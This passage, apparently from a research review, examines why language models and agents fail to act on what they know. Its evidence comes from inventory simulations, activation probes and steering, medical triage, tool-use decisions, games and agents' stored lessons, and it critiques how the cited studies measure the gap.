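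In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a privileged reference of this kind. Seven models ran a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The reference policy read simulator fields that the models never saw and finished with a net worth of 131,510, against 24,351 for GPT-5.5, the best model. GPT-5.5 had looked up all the relevant records before 97% of its orders and price changes. However, those records showed supplier quality only indirectly, through returns and reviews, so we can't tell how much of the gap a better decision-maker with the same records could have closed.

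Available actions matter as well as information. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, writes the best attainable score as J*(I, A), where I is what a policy knows and A is what it may do. In a simulated stock market, perfect knowledge of the market's hidden state raised the ratio of return to risk by 0.07 ± 0.08 when a program could only switch between two portfolios. When it could hold a different portfolio in each state, the gain was 0.28 ± 0.08. The Bayesian program in STOCKTAKE considers only a few order sizes and never pays for information about the canal or the supplier. This is one reason why models can beat it, as they did in 33 of 196 scored runs. (Deb and Krishnan left one seed out of the skill scores because the simple rule beat the Bayesian program there.)

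### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

Four models played all 50 seeds. The table's second column shows the share of 283 hidden problems that each model named at some point after the problem began.

| Model | Problems named | Average delay | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds on which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
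| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The models named problems about equally often and equally fast, but their costs differed widely. On average, Grok and DeepSeek did worse than a simple rule that ignores all the signs. DeepSeek beat this rule on more than half of the seeds, but some very bad seeds lowered its average. Which of the two models did worse depends on whether we use the mean or the median.

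The diagnosis scores are lenient because they don't penalize false alarms. A model that named all six problems every week would score 100% with no delay. The models also didn't keep naming a problem for as long as it lasted. They correctly named a real problem in 69% to 80% of the 677 weeks that had at least one.

### Freezing orders and overpaying for protection

Claude Sonnet 5's run on seed 1 is Deb and Krishnan's example of freezing. The model diagnosed the port congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order to wait for conditions to ease. From week 21 to week 24, it ended every week with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. In week 22 it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit. But those units were stuck in the congestion it had diagnosed, and the delayed orders arrived together when the port cleared in week 25.

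Refusing to order in week 22 probably did little harm. A sea order placed then could not have arrived before week 25, when the delayed units arrived anyway and only two weeks of demand remained. Any costly mistake either came earlier or was a failure to use enough air freight. The run still cost $562 less than the simple rule.

DeepSeek made the opposite error on seed 25, where the canal closed for only two weeks. In week 4 it wrote that a disruption was confirmed. Within two weeks it had fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, although 117 were already in transit and demand was about 20 a week. In week 6 it correctly noted that the canal was reopening, but it had already committed the money. Its skill on this seed was −1.45.

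Deb and Krishnan find no detection error in either run. However, week 4 was the first week of the closure, when traffic counts look the same as in a false alarm, and the prompt had warned the models about this. By the simulation's rates, a drop in traffic means a real closure about 71% of the time (0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20)). Unless DeepSeek had paid for a briefing on the canal, it was too certain. It may also have expected a long closure. The diagnosis score counts this rationale as a success because it names the canal, regardless of what it implies about the closure's likelihood or duration.

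Claude Sonnet 5 also overpaid for air freight. On each of the nine seeds where it did worse than the simple rule, its air freight bill was larger than the difference between their results. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was responding to real problems but spending too much on them. Flying in a unit for $15 to avoid a $20 loss saves money only if the chance of otherwise missing the sale is above 75%, assuming a leftover unit is worth nothing. The threshold is somewhat lower if a leftover unit can replace a later order.

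GPT-5.4 did less about the problems it named. On 63% of the seeds with quality problems, for example, it never ordered an inspection. Doing nothing about a problem it had named may have been sensible here, because an inspection costs more than it saves. In the worst quality state, 6% of units are defective, so a delivery of 20 contains 1.2 defective units on average. Each defective unit costs $15 to rework and at most another $20 in lost sales, so the average loss per delivery is at most $42. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of the defective units, which saves at most $29.

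### Did the models know what to order?

Deb and Krishnan conclude that these models fail mainly in control, not in state estimation. But a model that names the congestion and stops ordering may believe that stopping is right, a response Deb and Krishnan themselves call "intuitively appealing". If so, its action matches its belief, and it fails because it doesn't know a good policy.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gives a test for when getting the facts right but acting wrongly points to a fault in a model's decision. The facts being checked are sufficient only if at least one action would be right in every situation that shares them. Knowing that the port is congested is not sufficient, because the right order also depends on how much stock is already in transit.

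The same researchers tested systems that pick an action without writing out any reasoning. In one experiment, the prompt gave rules that determined the right action from the facts. A system called JEV read almost all the facts correctly but chose the right action only 79% of the time. Code that applied the rules to JEV's answers about the facts chose correctly 99.6% of the time. In a simulation of household tasks, giving JEV the relevant facts raised its accuracy by about 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16. JEV failed to apply the rules it was given in the first experiment, whereas in the household tasks it more often lacked the next step.

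All 200 runs of STOCKTAKE used the same prompt, which explained the costs and mechanics but gave no advice on strategy. The most useful addition would be a prompt that states the right rule for congestion, such as "keep placing modest orders, because they will arrive as the port clears." The prompt should not reveal whether the port is congested now. A model that still stopped ordering would have failed to use a rule it had been given.

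If the model's costs fell instead, it may have lacked the rule or only needed a reminder. A further test could distinguish these by prompting the model to write its own rule for a congested port before week 1 and then follow it. If it wrote a good rule and its costs fell just as far, it already had the policy.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested a related kind of help on 1,320 stock-ordering problems. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 alone and 0.538 when it saw the order quantity recommended by a standard formula and could override it. The formula alone scored 0.445. Seeing the quantity meant the model didn't have to know the formula or do the calculation, so the gain doesn't show which of the two it needed help with.

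Gemini's own ordering hardly responded to costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a unit's profit equalled the cost of storing it for one period, and in 76% when the profit was 19 times that cost. With the formula's orders, the share rose from 47% to 60%. Gemini knew both the profit and the storage cost, so mistaken beliefs about them can't explain its weak response, but it may not have known how much they should affect its orders.

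### What the Bayesian program knows and the models don't

The Bayesian program has the true rates at which problems start and end, while the models get only a description in words. At those rates, port congestion lasts just under five weeks on average, but the prompt describes it only as holding arrivals for a week. Based on that description, a model could reasonably have expected the 104 delayed units to arrive soon. Some of the gap in skill may therefore still come from missing knowledge about the world.

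Putting the rates in the prompt would show how much they matter. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, made a similar comparison with GPT-4o, a much older model. It designed a stock policy either by questioning a simulated shop owner or from a file with all the true figures. It did not do significantly better with the file (p = 0.66). A system that questioned the owner and passed the answers to optimisation software cut costs by about a third compared with either version. GPT-4o's main problem was working out a good policy, even when it had the information. Newer models may be better at this.

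### Shortages in correctly diagnosed weeks

Deb and Krishnan also report a "knowing-doing rate", the share of correctly diagnosed weeks in which the company still ran short. It ranged from 24% to 34% across the four models overall, and from 34% to 43% on the seeds with long port congestion. In these weeks, the models seem to have recognized a developing shortage but done too little about it.

But the models ran short less often in the weeks when they missed the problem (11% to 19%). Missing a problem can hardly have prevented shortages. As Deb and Krishnan point out, severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage may also result from an order placed several weeks earlier, before there was anything to diagnose. Counting how often the Bayesian program ran short in the same weeks would give a better idea of how many shortages the models could have avoided, and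 the fixed schedule makes this easy.

Each model played each seed only once, so any single result, including the two example runs, may be partly due to chance. The 0.85 difference in average skill between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek is probably too large to be explained by chance. The rationales are also an incomplete record of what the models knew, because a model's activations can carry information about its surroundings too, as Okcu and colleagues note.

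### Correct next steps in cancer care that models did not choose

*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the right action in a model's reasoning, whereas STOCKTAKE looks for the right diagnosis. The study gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer care, most of them based on clinical guidelines. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the correct next step but the scoring program did not mark the final decision as correct.

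This is closer to evidence of a use failure, because the text contains the action to take, but it accounts for only a small part of the models' mistakes. Qwen 3.6-Plus had the highest rate, 9.1% of all items, but it got roughly 69% of items wrong or only partly right, so about one in eight of its failures was of this kind. (The paper's conclusion gives the figure as "6% to 9% of failures", but its results section counts shares of all items.) Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, 3.1%, and also the lowest accuracy on the guideline items. It committed to an action more readily but often chose a wrong one.

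Even these cases don't always show that the model knew the answer. The program matches text, so a model that lists three treatments gets credit for mentioning the right one even if it doesn't know which to prefer. Typically, the guideline allowed several treatments, and the model listed the correct one and then asked for more information. But the researchers count questions with several permitted treatments among the 84% of guideline items that require the model to ask for more information before acting. So some of the models that asked instead of choosing may have been following the right policy.

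## Reading what a model knows from its activations

A model may know more than it writes in its rationale, so researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, each of the 28 layers produces 3,584 numbers for every token. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one fact from them.

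Most probes are linear. They multiply each activation h by a weight w, add up the results and a constant b, and turn the sum into a probability:

P(yes) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability 82%.

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many cases where they already know the answer, record the activations, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's predictions match those answers. They then test the probe on cases they left out of training. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so the studies below mostly use open models rather than the leading commercial ones.

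### Why a decoded fact may go unused

A flexible enough probe can do well on this test even if the model never worked out the fact, because the probe can compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. We can trust a probe more if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task.

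A control task doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Activations carry much of what was in the prompt, including details that don't affect the answer. To test whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. A common method is steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers, such as a probe's own weights, to the activations while the model runs.

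Probes also tend to decode facts about the situation, such as whether a door is open, and not the right policy for it.

### A maze with a key and a door

Okcu and colleagues ran their maze experiment, with its key and locked door, on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. At every step the model saw the whole 9 × 9 maze and whether it held the key, reasoned in writing, and moved one cell. They analysed 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they made the model choose a move without reasoning.

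Probes estimated the model's position in the game, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers combined these estimates into a probability for every possible state of the game and treated those probabilities as the model's belief. To infer its preferences, they fitted a value to each state so that the model's moves tended to lead to high-value states.

The regret of a move is the value of the best state the model could have reached minus the value of the one its move leads to. Since the belief covers several possible states, the researchers averaged the regret over them and split the average into two parts:

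belief-action gap = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

value of knowing the state = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)]

Here V(s, a) is the value of the state reached by making move a in state s, E is the average over the belief, a is the move the model made, and max is the maximum over alternative moves a′. Suppose the model's belief gives a 60% chance of being in cell 1 and a 40% chance of being in cell 2, and the model moves left.

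| Move | Value from cell 1 | Value from cell 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Left | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The best single move is up, so the belief-action gap is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0. If the model knew its cell, it could get 5.0 either way, so knowing the cell would add another 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0. The total regret is 3.0.

The next table gives the averages over all 3,194 decisions. Entropy measures how widely a belief spreads over different states.

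| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The belief-action gap shrank by 43% while the decoded belief became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs and preferences but did not give it a clearer picture of the maze.

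This conclusion depends heavily on the inferred values. After reasoning, they predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves from states left out of the fitting. Before reasoning, they predicted 29.2%, when guessing among four moves would get 25%. If the values are wrong about what the model prefers, a move that suits its real preferences adds to the gap anyway. Some of the gap may therefore be error in the values, and some of its fall may come from values that fit the later moves better. (The researchers caution against comparing the two percentages directly, because the model's moves without reasoning were more lopsided.)

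The drop in certainty may also be smaller than it seems. The probe identified the model's exact position in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% after, but the later probe read the last three tokens of the reasoning, where the activations may have reflected the coming move more than the position. When the researchers asked the model about the key, the door and nearby walls at different points in its reasoning, its answers became slightly more certain around the time it chose a move.

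In a separate four-room maze, fitting values to the correct moves instead of the model's own raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 45.4% to 96.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that the activations contain a clearer ranking of good moves than the model's behaviour shows. But the fitting procedure may instead have learned the route from the correct moves, which is the kind of problem that control tasks are meant to expose.

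Three decisions give more direct evidence. In each, the model walked into a wall, even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately. It surely knew that walking into walls is useless, so these look like failures to use that knowledge, unless it had misread the maze while deciding.

### How early the model settled on a move

Okcu and colleagues tested when the model settled on a move by interrupting its reasoning at many points and making it choose immediately. They defined commitment as the point after which its preferred move never changed again. In the median decision, commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. Where the reasoning text stated a decision, commitment had almost always come before the statement, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

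So about half of the reasoning came after the model had settled on a move. That doesn't make it useless, because it is clear only in hindsight that the model had settled. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, it still had a 9% chance of changing its preference again.

Changes in the model's preferred move rarely coincided with changes in which facts it had right. The researchers tracked six facts: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether the model had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, and the model went from right to wrong or wrong to right on any of these facts in only 14 of those cases. It switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it stayed right about all six facts.

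These facts don't determine the right move, though. A model can know where the nearest walls are and still choose a bad route to the key, so some of those switches may be planning mistakes rather than failures to act on what the model knew.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choice by combining the maze from one decision with the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model mostly followed the reasoning. It gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 13–17% to the move it had originally made in that maze.

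Adding a single sentence could also redirect the model. A remark that its second choice was the correct move always worked when the probability of the move it would eventually have made was below 70%, and still worked 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited activations at no more than the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Steering towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

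The comparison favours text because the transplanted reasoning could run to hundreds of tokens, while the edits affected a dozen at most and left the earlier reasoning in place, where the model could still use it. The probe also predicted how committed the model was to a move, but the edits were meant to change which move it chose. Okcu and colleagues say only that these particular edits gave little control, not that the model ignores the information.

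### A triage model that missed hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on medical triage using 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Doctors had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard. The model identified 65 of the 144 (45.1%) in its replies, while a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtract the first percentage from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

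The two figures measure different things. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it depends only on the ranking. The 45.1% also depends on how readily the model warns. Suppose a model scores every hazard between 0.3 and 0.6 and every harmless case below 0.3. Its AUROC is 100%, but if it warns only above 0.5, it could miss most of the hazards.

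Accuracy is a fairer comparison because it applies to both the probe and the model's replies. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, and the replies were right in 281 of 400, or 70%. Some of that difference comes from the scoring. A program counted a hazard as caught only if the reply contained a phrase from a list, such as "call your doctor", so it missed equivalent advice, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. When a better program scored the replies, the model caught 72.9% of the hazards, which removes about half of the reported gap. The hazards also included 21 privacy cases, where few of the listed phrases would be natural advice.

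The probe's task may also have been easier than the model's. Half of the cases were descriptions written by a doctor, and the other half were real messages from patients. Hazards made up 66% of the doctor's cases but only 6% of the patients' messages. A classifier that identified only who wrote the text, and called every doctor's case a hazard, would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of 83%. The probe also reached 96% AUROC at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so it may have relied largely on wording. Testing it on the doctor's cases alone would remove authorship as a clue.

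Asking the model a yes-or-no question about whether each message was hazardous would also have helped. If it correctly said yes and then failed to recommend action, the evidence of a use failure would be much stronger.

### Attempts to correct the misses from inside

Basu and colleagues tried several ways to make models act on the information in their activations. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which researchers can turn up or down. The others edited Qwen's activations. The table shows each method's best result, counting both the missed hazards it corrected and the hazards the model had caught before but now missed.

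| Method | Misses corrected | Catches lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: change hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: change random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard-related features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: strong steering at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: strong steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The researchers had trained another small network to break Qwen's activations into simpler features, and 3,695 of these differed between hazards and harmless cases. But setting the top 20 to the levels typical of caught hazards changed nothing.

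Strong steering at layer 23 did best, but left 76% of the misses uncorrected. Even this result may overstate how well steering works, because the researchers calculated the steering direction from the same caught and missed hazards they tested it on. They also counted only hazards, so the results don't show how many false alarms the steering caused.

We can't infer much from these failures about what the model knew. The model may not use the information the probe found, or may use it in a form that a single intervention at one layer can't reproduce. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags likely misses for a person to check. This could work well even if the model never recognised the hazards.

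### Opposite diagnoses of the same tool-using models

Cheng and colleagues, who had measured when four small models needed a calculator, also used a probe to decide when a model would call it. They extended the test to factual questions with a search tool. They forced the call when the probe predicted that the model needed the tool and blocked it otherwise. Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for the calculator on new arithmetic problems, and from 30.5% to 19.9% for the search tool on factual questions.

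The activations evidently contained the information needed for better decisions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar result for six models, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. But in arithmetic, a probe may only detect how long or complicated the sum is. A model can represent the length of a sum without representing that its answer will probably be wrong.

Cheng and colleagues treated the probe's prediction as the model's own judgement of whether it needed a tool. When the probe was right and the model acted differently, they counted a failure to turn knowledge into action. By this count, most of the errors were failures of this kind. However, they had trained the probe on the correct answers, so a perfect probe would make every wrong decision look like a failure to act on knowledge, whatever the model knew.

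The probe indicates that these models know when they need help but don't act on it, while their own statements indicate that they mostly don't know. The statements come from another test, in which researchers asked each model whether it needed a tool and then had it do the task. On arithmetic, the models' answers correlated only weakly with real need (0.07 to 0.23). The models still usually acted in line with their answers, contradicting them on just 2–20% of problems.

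Neither measure is conclusive. A model that has said yes or no may stick to its answer for consistency, and asking the question changed Qwen3-8B's decisions about the calculator on 49% of problems. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about the models' internal judgement is only correlational.

They did show that editing activations can control tool use. Steering along the direction that predicted a tool call corrected at least 94% of the wrong decisions in seven of eight tests, and 66% in the other. They did not steer along the direction that predicted need. If doing so had also led to more tool calls, that would have been better evidence that the models use information about need when deciding whether to call a tool.

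### What a decoded belief would be worth in a game

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games in which both players choose action A or B. The prompt listed the payoffs and all earlier rounds. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model didn't know. A probe estimated only this probability from the model's activations, and a program used the estimate to work out what to do.

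The researchers then calculated which action would have the highest payoff if the probe's estimate were correct. Choosing that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This percentage exaggerates the problem because the researchers scored the model on the probabilities it gave to A and B, so a model that gave the better action a 99% probability would still have earned slightly less than a program that always chose it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal payoffs, and acting on the probe's estimate would have recovered 96.2% of the shortfall.

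The model could form this belief with little inference. A predictor given only the information in the prompt estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, since the strategy is close to a count of past actions. In other tests, such as one on the game's equilibrium, the probe found more than the prompt's raw contents, but the payoff calculation didn't use those results.

The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does, and the model can choose it without using its belief about the opponent. In their sample prompt, B gives 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. Separate results for games where the best action depends on what the opponent does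 would show how much the models lost by not using their beliefs.

Stating the decoded belief in the prompt didn't reliably raise the models' payoffs. This suggests that they had trouble with the next step, working out the average payoff of each action and picking the higher one. They had to answer with a single letter and no written working, so this may be an execution failure like those in the running-total task. They also favoured the letter A, which is another problem separate from their knowledge of the opponent. When A was the better action, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but they were much less sure of B when B was better.

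Steering a model's activations towards a different opponent strategy brought its choices closer to those it would make against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, largely closed the gap between its stated beliefs and its play in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three.

### Knowing the speaker's attitude and knowing how to respond

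In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could mediate in simulated arguments between people from different cultures. The speaker the model had to address either didn't notice cultural differences, treated them as a threat, or played them down. Each of these attitudes calls for a different kind of response. The models' messages improved the speakers' attitudes less than reference messages written with a guide to the right strategy did.

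To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained probes on three small open models. Just before a model wrote its message, a probe could identify the speaker's attitude about 95% of the time. After the message, accuracy was 96% in the middle layers but only 83% in the last. When the prompt included the guide, accuracy stayed at about 99%. The researchers conclude that the models know the right strategy, but that their late layers lose this information during writing.

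However, the probes decoded only the attitude, not the strategy. A mediator may recognise that someone feels threatened without knowing what to say to them. Each attitude also had its own guide, so when the guide was in the prompt, the probes may have detected only which guide the model had received. The last layer mainly prepares the next token, so representing the speaker's attitude there may serve little purpose once the message is complete.

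Gemma 2 9B's results count against the researchers' explanation. With the guide in the prompt, the last-layer accuracy after the message rose from 80% to 100%, but keeping the information in the last layer was not enough to make the model's messages measurably better.

Training a probe to predict the strategy instead of the attitude would not help much, because each attitude has its own matching strategy and the labels would be the same. It would be more useful to tell the model the speaker's attitude and ask which strategy it would use. If it chose the wrong one, it would lack the right policy. If it chose the right one but then wrote an unsuitable message, it would have failed to use the strategy or to carry it out.

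## Agents that store lessons from experience and do not apply them

An agent's memory is easier to inspect than its activations because most of it is ordinary text. If a sound lesson was in the prompt when the agent made a mistake, researchers don't need a probe to show that the information was there. Agents that save lessons should therefore be a good place to look for failures to use information.

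A deployed language model normally doesn't learn from its work, because its weights stay fixed. Developers can add continual learning, meaning lasting change in an agent during deployment, by training the weights further or by giving the agent an external memory. With a memory, the harness saves an entry after each task, which may be a raw record of what the agent saw and did or a short lesson written by the model. When a new task arrives, a search program copies the entries that look most relevant into the prompt.

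Suppose a booking agent loses a customer's money by buying a cheap, nonrefundable ticket. The useful lesson is to check the refund rules before buying. The agent might never write this lesson down, or it might write a wrong one, such as "never buy cheap tickets". It might write the right lesson, but the program that searches its stored lessons might not find it when the next customer words the request differently. Or the lesson might be in the prompt, and the agent might still buy a ticket without checking.

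If the agent ignores the lesson, that is a use failure. If it never wrote the lesson, or wrote a wrong one, that is a knowledge failure, unless the model already knew about refunds from its training. A good lesson that stays in storage is harder to classify, because the model never saw it but the agent as a whole, including its memory, had it. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that external memory doesn't remove the main difficulty of continual learning. New training can overwrite old skills in the weights, while old and new entries in a memory compete for limited space in the prompt.

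### Tampering with an agent's memory

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents depend on what their memory supplies by changing the stored material and checking whether success rates changed. The study covered 13 models, nine environments (including household tasks, websites, maths and factual questions) and four memory systems. ExpeL collects its material before the test, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank update theirs during it, and G-Memory serves teams of agents.

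| Change | Raw records | Written lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Text removed, heading kept | Text removed, heading kept |
| Shuffle | Steps put in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Some words replaced with error codes |
| Irrelevant | Records of unrelated tasks | Unrelated general statements |
| Filler | Not used | Strings of symbols |

Changing the raw records usually hurt performance much more than changing the lessons. With G-Memory, Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of 134 simulated household tasks. It completed 47.8% when records of unrelated tasks replaced the hand-picked examples, and 77.6%, one task fewer than normal, when strings of symbols replaced the lessons. GPT-5.2 fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps in records of the agents' own earlier work. Six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters showed the same contrast, although the larger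 ones should have written better lessons.

The large drops in performance show that the models read the raw records, but they don't measure how much the original records had helped, because a model may also do worse by copying an unsuitable example.

ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so raw records could not have distracted the agent from them. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of website tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference and sometimes raised success slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have come partly from having a block of text in that position. Better performance with a memory therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned from its experience.

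### Three possible reasons for ignoring a lesson

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. One is that many lessons are too vague to guide an action. Another is that models give more weight to the current task than to retrieved lessons. To test the second, the researchers estimated how sensitive a model's output was to each part of its prompt, and found that the lessons consistently had little influence. However, they measured this only just before the agent's final action, and a lesson about how to search could have influenced the agent many steps earlier.

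The third cause is that some tasks don't require memory. On two sets of 100 factual questions, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL answered 62 and 48 correctly. With every change the researchers made to the lessons or the raw records, it still answered 63 to 65 correctly in the first set and 43 to 47 in the second.

A model may also get nothing from a lesson because it already knows it. One of the paper's sample lessons advises looking up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous, to avoid confusing people with similar names. A model that would have done this anyway behaves the same when the lesson is removed. If it also behaves the same when the lesson is corrupted, that is weak evidence that it ignores the lesson, because error codes replace only a few words and the advice is still easy to read. A better test would use lessons containing facts the model couldn't have known, such as which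 of two identical-looking buttons works. If the experimenter then swapped the buttons in the lesson, an agent that used its memory would press the other one.

Ignoring a lesson can also be sensible. Zhao and colleagues examined website tasks in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website, came from lessons that distracted the agent from what the user wanted. Other failures came from lessons that didn't fit the current page, or that led the agent to draw a conclusion before checking. In one case, a user wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers. The agent typed the search but didn't submit it, so the page showed other products. It then applied a lesson about what to do when results are missing, and told the user there were no Anker chargers. Without the lesson, it submitted the search and found several.

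These examples need some caution because a judge model's mistakes can affect them. In another case, the agent was asked about an order cancelled in 2022, but the answer counted as a success was about an order that dates from May 2023, according to another example in the paper.

Lessons can be better than raw records when the task changes. Hu and colleagues gave agents 200 simple household tasks, such as putting an object somewhere, followed by 200 in which the agent had to clean the object first. They compared these agents with others that practised only the cleaning tasks. Starting with the simple tasks made agents with raw records do 9.5 percentage points worse and agents with written lessons do 6.5 points better. In a second environment, the changes were −7.5 and +9.0 points.

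The written lessons evidently affected those agents' behaviour. A record of putting an object away leaves out the cleaning step, so copying it leads to failure, while a general lesson may still apply. But agents that practised only the cleaning tasks succeeded much more often with raw records (80.5%) than with written lessons (65.5%). After both kinds of practice, the two types of memory produced almost equal success rates, at 71.0% and 72.0%.

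### Pages of strategy and the same mistakes

Game-playing agents sometimes write down a sound strategy but don't follow it. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* by Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), four kinds of agents with memory played 128 games each of Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player adds one wall per turn to trap a cat before it reaches the edge of the board.

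Each game has a tempting but often poor move. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, even if this leaves them with few moves later. The researchers measured how often players avoided such moves when a clearly better one existed, as well as skills specific to each game, such as how well a wall cut off the cat's escape routes.

The 32 human participants improved on most of these measures after only a few games. In Othello, 10 of 11 players made better decisions in critical positions by the end, and all nine CircleCat players got better at closing exits. The agents' gains were erratic and often disappeared. Win rates rarely improved in either group. The median human win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row and did not change in the other two games.

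By game 50, one CircleCat agent had written a long strategy that included sealing gateways shared by several escape routes, instead of just blocking cells near the cat. In that game, the agent noticed that the cat was approaching the top edge but did not block an exit there until the cat was one step away. The cat escaped through another exit. The agent then made its strategy longer, but in game 51 the cat again got next to the top edge with two exits open, and the agent could block only one.

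Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to describe containment without turning it into a procedure. The agent seems to have failed to apply its strategy, but "seal shared gateways" is also an incomplete policy, because the player needs a way to find the gateways. An agent that can't work out the cat's shortest routes may be unable to follow its own advice. Showing the agent those routes on every turn would help separate the two problems. If it still waited until the cat was near the edge, it would be failing to use the strategy.

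A mistake in Four in a Row looks more like an execution failure. An agent with an even longer strategy checked for winning moves, as it should, and said that its next piece would complete a vertical line of four. It had misread the board, so the piece did not win.

In Othello, another agent recognised that it had only two legal moves and needed to work out where each one led. It later ran out of moves and lost 12 to 24. The account doesn't show that the other move was better, so the decisive mistake may have come much earlier. The researchers chose all these cases by hand, so the cases illustrate the kinds of failure but don't show how common each one is.

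### When the information never reaches the agent

Search agents give good evidence about retrieval failures, although they look for documents within one task, not lessons from earlier tasks. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 830 difficult questions. All six searched the same collection of about 100,000 documents, and people had already marked which ones contained enough information to answer each question.

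The researchers call an error a *retrieval gap* if the agent's searches never returned any of those documents. They call it a *utilization gap* if the searches returned at least one and the agent still didn't answer correctly. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of errors in five of the six agents, and 48.0% in the sixth, Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost as accurate as Kimi (68.6% against 69.2%), but most of its errors were retrieval gaps.

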